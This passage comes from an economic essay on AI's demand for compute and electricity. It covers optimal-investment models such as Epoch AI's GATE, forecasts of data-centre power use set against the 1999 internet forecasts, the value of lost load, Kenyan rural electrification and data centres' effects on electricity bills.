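The formula gives the amount of compute for science that is best for society. Companies have reason to buy less, because they capture only part of the benefit of a discovery.

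### A model that would spend $25 trillion a year

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Epoch AI built a model, *GATE* (2025), to calculate how much the world ought to invest in it. GATE combines three parts:

- **From money to compute.** Investment buys chips and data centres or pays for research into better hardware and software. Very fast expansion costs more per chip, and there are limits on energy and waste heat.
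- **From compute to automation.** More training compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. More inference compute provides more digital workers for those tasks, and can also stand in for some training.
- **From automation to output.** AI, people and ordinary capital produce goods together. The economy consumes part of the output and invests the rest, some of it in more AI.

A user can also add an input that investment can't increase, such as land. The model then computes the investment path that maximizes total consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption.

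According to Epoch AI, the best investment in AI for 2025 in one simulation was $25 trillion, about a fifth of the world's GDP that year. The industry's actual spending was far lower, reaching about $1 trillion in 2026. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, which describes a paper by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, projects a total of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032.

The $25 trillion figure is based on what workers around the world earn, about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all of their work, half a year of it would be worth $25 trillion, so spending that much would pay off even if it brought full automation forward by only six months. This rough calculation ignores the other costs of the work and the fall in wages that would follow.

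Epoch AI acknowledges that such a large gap between optimal and actual spending is puzzling. One explanation is that the world invests far too little. GATE's investor is an imaginary planner who counts every benefit to society, while a real company counts only its profit, which competition may reduce to a small part of the gain.

Another explanation is that the model makes automation too easy. GATE ranks all tasks by how much compute they need and doesn't separate physical from mental ones, so enough compute eventually automates plumbing as well as programming. It also omits shortages of training data. These simplifications leave out much of what Jones and Shulman disagree about. The $25 trillion figure illustrates how much would be at stake if compute alone could automate the economy, but it is poor evidence that compute can do so.

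Epoch AI reports that investors in the model can still reinvest more than a fifth of yearly output in AI when they don't know in advance how much compute automation will take, although this uncertainty might be expected to make them more cautious. The model's near-term forecasts are harder to defend. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* points to the default scenario, in which the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027.

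### Energy as the last scarce input

If investors can build AI workers, robots and factories in any quantity, growth will depend on whatever they can't build. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that in the very long run this will be land and energy. He uses a standard production function:

**Output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1**

A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and AI), K is capital and W is the fixed resource. Suppose W is energy and c is 0.1. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while energy stays constant, output rises 501-fold. One more worker then adds half as much output as before, while one more unit of energy adds 501 times as much.

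Barnett expects better technology to offset the fall in the value of a worker for many years, but doubts that it can do so forever. Growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, wages would fall towards the cost of running an AI worker, which is mostly the cost of energy. He puts the chance that human wages drop below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, though people could live on other income.

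Restrepo is less worried, because AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, the combined income from wages, land and similar resources would rise. That total could rise without wages rising, so people who own no land might not benefit.

Energy on Earth would eventually limit the growth in compute that Restrepo assumes, though that limit is distant. He puts the world's present computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second and its long-run potential at 10⁵⁴. Using his range for the brain's computing capacity, computers as efficient as the brain could perform between 5 × 10³⁰ and 5 × 10³² operations per second if they used all of the 10¹⁶ watts in Shulman's estimate for the planet. That is billions of times the present capacity but less than a billion-trillionth of Restrepo's long-run figure, so almost all of the growth would need energy from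 space or computers far more efficient than the brain.

A high return to energy doesn't make computing its best use. In Barnett's formula, another unit of energy is worth 501 times as much because all production requires it, including production by robots and factories. AI might still outbid some other users. Barnett imagines machines bidding up the price of land until people can't afford to grow food on it. Few people would conclude from the machines' ability to pay that they should have the land.

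It is also unclear whether energy would be expensive along the way. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, an online essay, describes two familiar principles that conflict. Adding skilled workers has historically created new uses for skilled work, which suggests that the chips, electricity and robots behind AI would stay valuable. But manufactured goods have historically become cheaper as production grew, which suggests that these inputs would too. The price at any moment depends on whether new uses or new supply grows faster, and neither principle determines which.

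### What the productivity figures show so far

If compute were already removing important bottlenecks, output per hour of work should be rising unusually fast. American labour productivity growth has risen from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent a year, according to a paper by the economist Chad Syverson for the think tank EIG (2026), and he thinks AI may be starting to contribute. The faster rate would make GDP per person 7 per cent higher after a decade than the slower rate would, but it is still below the nearly 3 per cent a year of the boom from 1995 to 2004.

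The timing of the pickup suggests that AI is not its main cause. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

TFP gives an even weaker signal. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of TFP that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. This measure grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 per cent. Such a gap can appear when companies give each worker more equipment without using it any better.

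Some economists think the economy is entering the rising part of a "J-curve", in which firms spend time and money on a new technology before they benefit from it, a view reported by Ma (2026) in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. In a July interview with a Chinese business outlet, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, described how this early spending could hide AI's benefits (冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*). He said some firms have hired people to experiment with AI and have nothing to show for it yet, which lowers their measured productivity. Most haven't really adopted it, and perhaps a tenth have found ways to gain a lot.

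Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, still called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large" in November. He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent together with the rise in share prices. The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment. These gains come from extra spending, so they do not measure what the equipment produces.

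In July, Furman estimated that AI had added a total of perhaps half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, or about $170 billion a year in the American economy. Dividing this by the 140 to 170 TWh that AI-focused data centres used worldwide in 2025 gives roughly $1,000 to $1,200 per megawatt-hour. This rough estimate could be too low, because American users accounted for only part of that electricity, or too high, because consumption has grown since. It is an average that does not subtract the cost of chips, and it is in the same range as the revenue of AI cloud companies. It provides no evidence yet of the far larger hidden value that Handmer's and Shulman's examples imply.

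Jones and Shulman would both expect a small effect in 2026, so seeing one can't settle their argument. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic imply that the world had the equivalent of 15 to 20 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If each chip did as much as one brain, which is generous given current software, they would add about 0.2 per cent to the thinking capacity of 8 billion people. Shulman explains the weak effect of past computers in the same way.

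The figures are harder to reconcile with GATE's default scenario, since nothing in them suggests growth of 23 per cent in 2027. They will also soon begin to show which of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations is more accurate. American growth would pass 6 per cent by 2030 in the simulation where AI makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry, but would stay close to 2 per cent in the slower one. Furman expects labour productivity to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year, which is much closer to the slower simulation.

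## How reliable are forecasts of AI's electricity demand?

If AI keeps earning more from electricity than other uses do, its share of the supply should keep rising. Energy agencies forecast that data centres' share will rise through 2030. In 1999, forecasters also expected the internet's share to rise, but they were badly wrong about how much power it would need.

### Half the grid for the internet

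In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the United States would have to dig more coal to power its PCs. They calculated that 100 million devices on the internet used 290 TWh a year, or 8 per cent of American electricity, and that other computers and chip factories brought the total to 13 per cent. According to American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo*, they thought it reasonable to expect half of the grid to power the digital economy "within the next decade", though later accounts often give the deadline as 2020. RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* notes that they had prepared the work for a society funded by a coal-industry association.

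Their figures imply that the average device, with its share of the network, drew about 330 watts day and night. Researchers at the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) replaced the assumptions with measurements where they could. In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), they cut the estimate of internet-related use by a factor of about eight, which lowers 8 per cent to about 1 per cent.

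Berkeley Lab (2001) describes Mills's forecast as a rise from 8 per cent to half of all electricity over two decades, roughly a sixfold increase. The same increase from 1 per cent would have given about 6 per cent, so most of the error was in the estimate of current use. Growth was also slower than expected, and data centres used only about 2 per cent of American electricity in 2010, according to a presentation by NASEO, an association of state energy officials.

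National statistics already gave reason for doubt. Koomey notes in *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again* that American electricity use grew more slowly from 1996 to 2000 than in the four years before, although the economy grew faster. Power companies still overbuilt. Lovins (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that they ordered more than 225 GW of new capacity between 1997 and 2003, partly because of the internet, and that demand took a decade or two to catch up.

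### Why the flat years ended

According to Lovins, computing services grew by 550 per cent in the years up to 2018, while the world's data centres used only 6 per cent more electricity. Each unit of computing therefore took about 84 per cent less electricity by 2018.

Some of this saving came from better cooling and can't be repeated. Lovins reports that for every 100 units of energy their servers used, large data centres used an average of 150 more in 2007, mainly for cooling, and 56 more in 2024. That change alone cuts a site's electricity use by 38 per cent. AI sites in the United States already use only about 15 extra units, so even perfect cooling and power equipment would cut their electricity use by no more than 13 per cent.

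Companies then began to install AI servers in large numbers. Berkeley Lab's latest estimate, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), counts 16.3 million servers in American data centres in 2018, nearly all of them conventional. By 2024 there were 30.9 million, including 4.2 million with AI chips. New chips did more work per unit of energy, but companies bought so many, and each drew so much power, that total electricity use rose.

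### Counting machines

Smith and colleagues start from shipments of servers and AI chips. They use the machines' expected lifetimes to estimate how many are running, multiply by the average power each one draws, and add storage, networking and cooling. This gives 192 TWh for the United States in 2024 and 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 per cent of the country's electricity. They also vary the assumptions:

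| Change from the main case | US data-centre use in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| 15% more custom AI chips, such as Google's | 664 TWh |
| Inference servers are busier and draw more power when idle | 782 TWh |
| All assumptions at their lowest or highest | 521 or 843 TWh |

The share of time that servers are busy matters more than any other assumption in the table. In the main case, inference servers are busy only 20 per cent of the time in 2030, because companies need enough of them for the busiest hour. An idle server draws 20 per cent of its rated power, so a 10 kW server that draws full power when busy would average 3.6 kW.

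Training servers are much busier, but for the mix of work expected in 2030, these assumptions put average draw at no more than about 46 per cent of rated power. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site uses 71 per cent. If every AI server in the country averaged that share, the 2030 total would be around 870 TWh, above the top of Berkeley Lab's range. The true average is probably between the two, since labs that are short of compute keep their chips busier than most companies do.

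AI chip shipments are also hard to predict beyond existing orders, which cover six months to two years. The market researchers who supply Berkeley Lab's data cut their forecasts of 2030 shipments by as much as half between recent editions, but raised their revenue forecasts because they now expect fewer but more powerful chips.

### Counting tasks

Another method starts from the work that AI will do:

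**Electricity = tasks × tokens per task × energy per token**

Suppose AI does a full day's work for each of 100 million people, 250 days a year. That makes 25 billion workdays. If each takes 10 million tokens at one joule per token, the total is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, or 69 TWh. This table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Range | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 to 200 million | 35 to 139 TWh |
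| Energy per token | 0.3 to 3 joules | 21 to 208 TWh |
| Tokens per workday | 1 to 100 million | 7 to 694 TWh |

Tokens per workday affects the result most because it is the least certain input. Its range is wide, but the AI Security Institute's round numbers for long tasks vary even more. Token count and energy per token are also related. An agent with a very high token count mostly rereads earlier text, which takes much less energy per token than writing, so combining the highest token count with the highest energy per token would overstate demand.

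Forecasts over several decades also depend on economic growth. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) adds AI computing to a model of the American energy system. AI's electricity use in mid-century ranges from 56 per cent below the main case to 146 per cent above it, depending on how strongly demand is assumed to respond to income. Varying the response to price changes electricity use by no more than 5 per cent. Price probably matters so little because the main case assumes no gains in efficiency, so the cost of computing hardly changes. In the scenario with fast efficiency gains, demand falls to a level that the researchers themselves consider implausibly low.

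### The trouble with a typical query

People often estimate AI's energy use by multiplying the number of prompts by the energy a typical prompt uses. This can give too low a total when a few prompts use much more than the rest. If nine prompts use 0.3 watt-hours each and the tenth uses 5, the estimate is 3 watt-hours, but the actual total is 7.7.

Garland and Heneghan (2026) find a similar pattern in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, which simulates requests to leading models. The median request uses 0.297 watt-hours, close to the figures that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have published, but the mean is 0.797 watt-hours. The most demanding tenth of requests use 58 per cent of the energy.

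For an Australian university with 20,000 students, multiplying the median energy use by the number of messages people send gives about 5 MWh a year. The full model gives 17.3 MWh, 3.4 times as much. In a scenario for 2030 with heavy use of agents, the full model gives 15 times as much as the simple method. That scenario assumes each message triggers an average of 2.2 requests to the AI model, many with long documents attached.

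The 15-fold gap measures the error in the simple method and doesn't predict how fast energy use will grow. The 2030 scenario assumes today's efficiency, and a 17-fold improvement by then would keep the university's use at its present level. That is quite possible, since the IEA finds that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. The study's mix of tasks is also an assumption, because providers don't publish one. But the basic point is sound, and it matters more as agents do more of the work.

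### Two agencies with different answers

The IEA expects the world's data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025 and around 3 per cent of all electricity. The 2025 edition of its forecast put the 2030 figure at 945 TWh, as *The IEA Weighs in* notes. The forecast barely changed even though planned investment rose sharply, because shortages of equipment and grid connections got worse. The IEA thinks demand could exceed its central projection after 2030 if these shortages ease.

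Berkeley Lab's forecast for the United States is about 50 per cent higher than the IEA's, which was roughly 430 TWh in the 2025 edition. If Berkeley Lab's US forecast and the IEA's world forecast are both right, data centres outside the United States will use only about 300 TWh in 2030, up from about 230 TWh in 2024. That growth of less than a third in six years seems too low, so at least one of the forecasts is probably wrong.

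Both agencies count machines, but Berkeley Lab doesn't model shortages of grid power. Its main case also assumes that all of the world's custom AI chips go to the United States, although Google runs some of its own abroad. These two assumptions could make the 649 TWh figure too high, while the low average draw could make it too low.

Other forecasts have changed quickly. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, raised its forecast range for American data centres' electricity use in 2030 by 60 per cent. But estimates of present use agree much better than they did in 1999, when they differed by a factor of eight. For 2024, the IEA's figure for the United States is 183 TWh and Berkeley Lab's is 192 TWh, a gap of 5 per cent.

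### Lovins and the risk of overbuilding

Amory Lovins, an energy-efficiency advocate who challenged Mills in 1999, argued in May 2025 that utilities were about to repeat the mistake. American utilities' forecasts from 2012 to 2023 were on average 23 per cent too high. He also estimated that the energy needed for a given piece of AI work falls by about 75 per cent a year. At that rate, AI use has to quadruple every year just to keep its electricity demand steady, so a power station that takes 20 to 30 years to pay for itself is a risky investment.

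AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 because the amount of AI work grew even faster than efficiency. If Lovins is right about how quickly efficiency improved, the work rose sixfold. His claim that AI's effect on electricity demand was barely detectable is out of date.

His estimates of data centres' share of growth have held up better. He expected them to account for 5 to 10 per cent of the growth in the world's electricity use up to 2030, and in 2025 they accounted for about 8 per cent. He thought a quarter of American growth was plausible, and Berkeley Lab's main case implies a third. That third assumes all other American demand will grow by 24 per cent in six years. If other demand grows by half as much, data centres will account for about half of the total growth.

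### Quiggin's 20 terawatt-hours

In *AI Electricity use*, the economist John Quiggin, who blogs as John Q (2026), estimated the American AI industry's electricity use from OpenAI's accounts. The company spent about $8 billion in 2025 on serving its customers. Quiggin assumed that a quarter of this paid for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives 20 TWh. He doubled that to 40 TWh to include the rest of the industry. This is 1 per cent of the country's electricity, a share he expected to double by 2030.

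OpenAI's reported capacity shows that 20 TWh is too high. That capacity grew from 0.6 GW to about 1.9 GW during 2025, so it probably averaged around 1.2 GW. Running 1.2 GW at full power for a year would take between 10 and 11 TWh, and about half of the compute went to research, so serving customers took around 5 TWh. The 20 TWh estimate is too high because it assumes that electricity makes up a quarter of the cost. With the 7 per cent share and the 8.34-cent price in Epoch AI's data-centre model, Quiggin's method gives 6.7 TWh.

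His total for the industry is probably still too low, because it leaves out training. Labs spend more than half of their compute on research and training. He replied to a critic that labs train models mainly to make them bigger and that keeping existing ones up to date takes little computing, but training uses power whatever its purpose.

Quiggin also asks how much electricity AI would need to justify the companies' stock-market values. He multiplies present use by about 50 and gets an increase equal to half of American electricity demand, which he calls impossible. Fifty times the corrected 6.7 TWh is about 335 TWh, or 8 per cent of American electricity. That would be hard to supply but not impossible, and it is close to the roughly 360 TWh that Berkeley Lab expects AI servers to use in 2030.

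His doubts about customers are stronger than his doubts about power. He argues that most people won't pay much for a chatbot and that agents' mistakes build up when nobody checks them. He estimates that a trillion-dollar company would need about $100 billion of revenue a year, and he wrote in June that there was "simply no way" demand could grow enough. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October, which is strong evidence against his view, though OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is consistent with it.

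### One data centre, five requests

Utilities also forecast demand from requests for grid connections. Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW data centre and asks five utilities for a connection. Each utility has a genuine request, but together the requests add up to 2,500 MW, five times the data centre's actual demand.

Lovins explains that requesting a grid connection usually costs nothing, so developers apply at several sites and technology companies spread requests across regions in case one is slow. Some landowners apply only because land with a promised connection sells for more. He cites a former Microsoft energy executive's estimate that AEP, a large American utility, had received requests for 80 to 90 GW, of which only 15 GW was likely to be real. In Texas, requests from all large new users rose from 41 to 99 GW in the year to February 2025.

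Even real projects use less power than their developers request. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use about half of their connection capacity on average. If AEP's 85 GW all ran around the clock, it would use about 745 TWh a year, more than Berkeley Lab forecasts for all the country's data centres in 2030. The 15 GW likely to be real would use 66 TWh a year at half capacity.

Construction is better evidence. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, but that only around a fifth of planned gas power projects at American data centres have begun clearing land or building. Lovins wants regulators to make developers guarantee payment for the power they request. This would deter landowners with no customer, but a rich company might still pay for several places in the queue because a year's delay costs it so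 much.

### What rising demand reveals about returns

A company that orders chips and a grid connection expects to earn more than they cost. Forecasts based on those orders reflect that expectation, which may be wrong. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA, but they add little independent evidence because power companies are partly responding to the same expectations.

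Electricity use alone wouldn't show whether the investments had paid off. It could be high even if they hadn't, because a finished site costs so little to run that its owner would keep the chips on even without recovering the cost of construction. It could also be low when returns are good. If turbines arrive late, AI companies will use less power than they want, and each megawatt-hour will be worth more to them. If engineers cut the energy per task faster than customers add tasks, electricity use can fall while AI companies earn more per megawatt-hour.

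## Could other uses of energy be worth more to society?

The top AI labs can pay more for a megawatt-hour than almost any other user, but society might gain more if another user got it, because bids depend on the bidders' budgets and leave out everyone else's gains and losses.

Suppose a family that earns $100,000 a year would pay up to $500 for a little more electricity, and a family that earns $1,000 would pay up to $50. The richer family would outbid the poorer one, even though the poorer family would give up ten times as large a share of its income. Economists sometimes correct for this by assuming that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. The poorer family's $50 then counts as much as $5,000 from the richer one.

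### What a blackout costs

The value of lost load is what electricity users would pay to avoid losing a unit of supply without warning. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), which the operator of the main Texas grid commissioned, estimates it from surveys. Households reported what they would pay to avoid various outages, and businesses reported what the outages would cost them. These are the results for an outage on a weekday afternoon:

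| Users | Value per MWh, 1-hour outage | Value per MWh, 8-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| Households | $3,964 | $1,407 |
| Small businesses | $666,907 | $195,591 |
| Medium and large businesses | $22,721 | $6,507 |
| All users | $35,685 | $10,435 |

The one-hour average is about six times the $5,700 per megawatt-hour that Dylan Patel says Anthropic earned from inference at its peak. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, published by the electricity network companies' association, gives a similar British figure of £23,271 per megawatt-hour.

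A Texan shop that uses 2 kW would lose about $1,300 in an hour-long blackout at the small-business rate, because it couldn't serve its customers. But it already has all the electricity it wants, so an additional planned megawatt-hour would be worth very little to it. These figures therefore don't mean that new power should go to Texan shops instead of data centres.

The difference between what an outage costs and what a buyer will pay for power is clearer for metal producers. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Values of customer reliability* (2024) puts the cost of sudden outages for large metals plants at A$5,380 per megawatt-hour, or about US$3,500 at an exchange rate of 65 cents. That is about nine times the US price of the aluminium a smelter can make with a megawatt-hour. Outages can damage equipment and leave workers idle, so a plant may lose far more than the value of the metal it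 would have made. Smelters looking for a new power contract want to pay $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour. The Australian estimate is rough because it rests on only four sites.

Value per megawatt-hour can also be misleading. NERA found that British customers care more about avoiding a power cut in winter than in summer, but the value per megawatt-hour is lower in winter because they use more electricity then.

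The value of lost load matters if new data centres make blackouts more likely. Suppose a grid falls 1,000 MWh short over one hour. A one-gigawatt data centre that shut down for that hour would lose about $2.6 million at market rents for H100 chips. Cutting off a typical mix of Texan customers instead would cost them $35.7 million, so the data centre should shut down first.

If the grid could cut off only households, they would lose about $4 million by Brattle's estimate, less than the $5.7 million of revenue at Anthropic's peak. A rule based only on willingness to pay might keep the AI running and cut power to the homes. Many people would object, partly because the household figure depends on what families can afford and partly because an average doesn't show the losses of the few people who rely on medical equipment.

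### A first connection in Kenya

Some 600 million people in Africa alone have no electricity, and a first light bulb or phone charger seems an obvious candidate for the best use of energy. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) tested this in western Kenya in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*. Working with the country's rural electrification agency, they randomly assigned 150 communities that already had a transformer nearby to one of four prices for a household connection. Households paid the usual $398 in 75 communities, and were offered a connection for $284 in 25, for $171 in another 25 and for free in the last 25 (Meyo and Smith, *Last mile electrification*).

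Demand fell sharply as the price rose. Households that did connect used very little electricity, and the researchers found no meaningful effects on income, health or education in the medium run. In a 2019 version of the paper, Lee and colleagues estimated that the consumer surplus from connecting a community (what the connections are worth to households before they pay for them) was only about a fifth of the construction cost.

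The dispute is over whether this shows that a connection does little good or that the households were too poor to pay for it. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such experiments, notes that most households earned less than $1,000 a year. Those without electricity spent an average of $5.55 a month on energy, so $398 was about six years of that spending, due all at once. Practical Action, a development charity, finds that letting extremely poor Kenyans pay in instalments makes them willing to pay roughly as much as other people.

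Giving more weight to dollars that go to poorer people could also reverse the result. If the taxpayers who fund the connections earn five times as much as the households that receive them, and an extra dollar is worth five times as much to those households as to the taxpayers, a benefit of 20 cents per dollar of cost breaks even.

But the same weighting makes a stronger case for giving people money. A household that values a connection at a fifth of its construction cost would rather have the money. Poverty can only indirectly explain why free connections produced so little measurable improvement, in that families who can't afford appliances have little to plug in. IGC's *The social and economic impacts of electrification* suggests that subsidised appliances, more reliable power and less leakage of construction funds could all raise the return. The experiment is therefore good evidence against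 this programme as the agency ran it, but much weaker evidence about what electricity could do for people with the means to use it.

These households lack wires, appliances and money, and they hardly compete with AI for energy. If 100 million of them each used 10 kWh a month, they would need 12 TWh a year, about 2.5 per cent of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

### Cars, heat, water and fuel

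Other uses would need much more power. The table shows the estimated highest electricity price at which each would pay for itself, using illustrative prices and ignoring interest. The first price is based only on the value of the fuel that the electricity replaces or the product it makes. The second also subtracts equipment and other costs.

| Use | Assumptions | Break-even price before other costs | After other costs |
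|---|---|---|---|
| Electric car | 0.3 kWh a mile; replaces a 30-mpg car with petrol at $3.60 a gallon; costs $5,000 more over 150,000 miles | $400/MWh | $290/MWh |
| Heat pump | 3 units of heat per unit of electricity; replaces a 90%-efficient boiler with gas at $50/MWh; costs $5,000 more over 180 MWh of heat | $167/MWh | $83/MWh |
| Desalination | 3.5 kWh per m³; water sells for $1 and other costs are 50 cents | $286/MWh | $143/MWh |
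| Synthetic petrol | 20 kWh per litre; fuel sells for 60 cents and other costs are 30 cents | $30/MWh | $15/MWh |

The prices for cars and heat pumps are for power delivered to the home. If the local wires add $80 per megawatt-hour, drivers could afford about $210 per megawatt-hour at the power station, but households with heat pumps could afford almost nothing. Those households could afford much more if the heat pump replaced expensive heating oil, or if they lived in a country where gas is more expensive.

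A top lab could outbid all of these users, since it could pay around $1,700 per megawatt-hour after covering its other costs. The driver and the desalination plant would outbid a small cloud company that could afford only $75.

Electric cars also reduce carbon emissions, a benefit their owners aren't paid for. A megawatt-hour moves the car in the table about 3,300 miles and avoids burning 111 gallons of petrol, which would emit roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide. If a tonne does $100 of damage, this adds about $100 to the social value of the megawatt-hour. That is enough to matter when comparing the car with a small cloud company's use of the electricity, but not with a leading lab's.

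### How data centres change other people's bills

Suppose a town's customers use 100 MWh an hour. Energy costs $30 per MWh, and the wires and other fixed costs come to $4,000 an hour, so customers pay $70 per MWh. Then a data centre starts using another 10 MWh an hour.

If the extra power has to come from an old plant that costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run, and the market pays every plant the same price, the price of energy rises to $40 for everyone. The fixed costs are now spread over 110 MWh, so they fall to $36 per megawatt-hour and the total is $76. If a new plant can supply the power at the original $30, the total falls to $66. But if the data centre needs new lines that cost more than $400 an hour, the fixed cost per megawatt-hour rises. Whether the neighbours gain or lose depends on which of these effects is largest.

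*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates how data centres affect energy prices. It models 3,368 coal, gas and oil generating units in the United States and finds the cheapest way to meet demand in each region and hour from 2021 to September 2025, allowing for outages. It then repeats the calculation without the data centres' demand. Because operators don't publish their hourly electricity use, the paper compares four scenarios, from fairly low use to every site running at full capacity all the time.

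Data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by 2 to 6 per cent on average. By late 2025 the increase was between 50 cents and $2 per megawatt-hour nationally, but around $5 in the region that includes Virginia's cluster of data centres. Texas has the second-largest concentration, but the increase there was less than $1, probably because companies have built new power supply quickly. By 2028, prices could be about 20 per cent higher than they would be without data centres if companies build a moderate number of them, and 50 per cent higher if companies build all the data centres they have announced and run them nonstop.

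In one of the middle scenarios, generators received $12.6 billion more over the whole period than the extra electricity cost them to produce. This is mostly a transfer from buyers, including the data centres, to the owners of power stations. More than half of it arises in regions with regulated utilities, where it should eventually go back to customers.

Kay and colleagues estimate that by 2025 data centres added 5 to 16 million tons of carbon dioxide a month. At $51 of damage per ton, these emissions cost society between $3 billion and $9.7 billion a year. American data centres used roughly 200 TWh, so the cost is at most about $50 per megawatt-hour.

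The model keeps the same power stations when it removes the data centres. If demand from data centres led companies to build some of the new plants, removing the data centres should also remove those plants, and the true effect on prices is smaller than the model estimates. The model also leaves out the cost of power lines, which makes up much of a household's bill.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, look at the whole bill and reach the opposite conclusion. Two of the three work at EPRI, the power industry's research institute. Developers may choose states with cheap power, so a simple comparison of states would confuse cause and effect. The paper avoids this problem by using the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables run along the highways and data centres are built near the cables, so a state with more planned highway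 tends to have more data centres for reasons unrelated to its electricity prices today.

Watten and colleagues find that data centres lowered household electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. They report a fall of 3.5 per cent for each doubling of data-centre capacity, but their equation uses a function close to a logarithm, so a doubling implies a fall of about 2.4 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 8 per cent. The effect is half as large for 2019 to 2024 alone.

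The method works only if old highway plans affect power prices solely through data centres, after allowing for population, income and region. Large states have more highway, and they may differ from small ones in other ways that affect prices. When the researchers compare each state with itself over time, the effect is close to zero. The paper is therefore better evidence that data centres did not raise household rates much before 2025 than that they lowered rates.

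Timing could explain some of the disagreement, since neighbours may pay more for electricity until new supply arrives and less afterwards. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) finds a lag in grid construction three years after the first data centres arrive in a county. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consulting firm E3, cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small rise in retail rates after data centres first entered a county.

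Much larger estimates look doubtful. *Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) compares areas near AI companies' data centres with similar areas before and after the release of models such as GPT-3 and Llama 2. It links the releases to wholesale electricity prices up to 25 per cent higher in the worst-affected part of the PJM grid, and to 0.5 to 1 additional outages a year. It also finds terawatt-hours of extra fossil generation, but training a model of GPT-3's size takes about a thousandth of a terawatt-hour. The releases probably coincided with other growth at the same sites.

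### Who pays for the next power station?

The most recent evidence from PJM is worse for households. Besides buying energy, PJM holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. In the July 2026 auction, the price reached its legal maximum of $325 per megawatt per day, and PJM still secured about 6.8 GW less than the grid needs. *The AI boom's hidden electricity bill* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total to data centres. The $6.3 billion comes to $94 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses and the data centres themselves pay part of it.

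Such a price is a small part of a data centre's costs. One gigawatt of capacity at $325 per megawatt per day costs $119 million a year, or 1.4 per cent of the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site costs to own and run. The price rise therefore does little to discourage the customers whose demand caused it.

Some states want large new users to guarantee their payments. Watten and colleagues cite Kansas, Michigan and Delaware, which have pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts. Suppose a utility builds power lines for a data centre, the lines cost $30 million a year for 15 years, and the data centre closes after five. The other customers would owe the remaining $300 million. If a contract required the data centre to pay at least 80 per cent of the cost for the full term, the other customers would owe $60 million, as long as the company that signed the contract was still solvent.

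A minimum bill doesn't stop data centres from raising the auction price that everyone pays. The credit-rating agency Moody's, quoted by Lichtenberg, says some other American markets require large new customers to contract directly for their supply, so that they pay for the new power stations. Seven technology companies also signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge that the White House issued in March 2026. Kay and colleagues are unsure whether companies' offers to pay for upgrades will keep costs off other customers' bills, because regulators still have to turn those offers into rates.

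### What AI gives away

AI also has benefits that don't appear in anyone's revenue, and Kay and colleagues say a full account would have to weigh them against the damage from emissions. One such benefit is consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. In Handmer's example, a user who pays $100 a month for a subscription worth $1,000 a month gains a surplus of $900 a month.

Economists can estimate this surplus from a demand curve, but the estimate depends on demand at prices nobody has observed. Suppose the elasticity of demand for AI is 1.1 at today's price. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the surplus is 45 per cent of revenue, or $59 billion a year on the $130 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic take in. If the elasticity is 1.1 at every price, the surplus is ten times revenue, or $1.3 trillion. The two curves are almost the same near today's price and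 differ only in how much people would buy if AI became many times more expensive.

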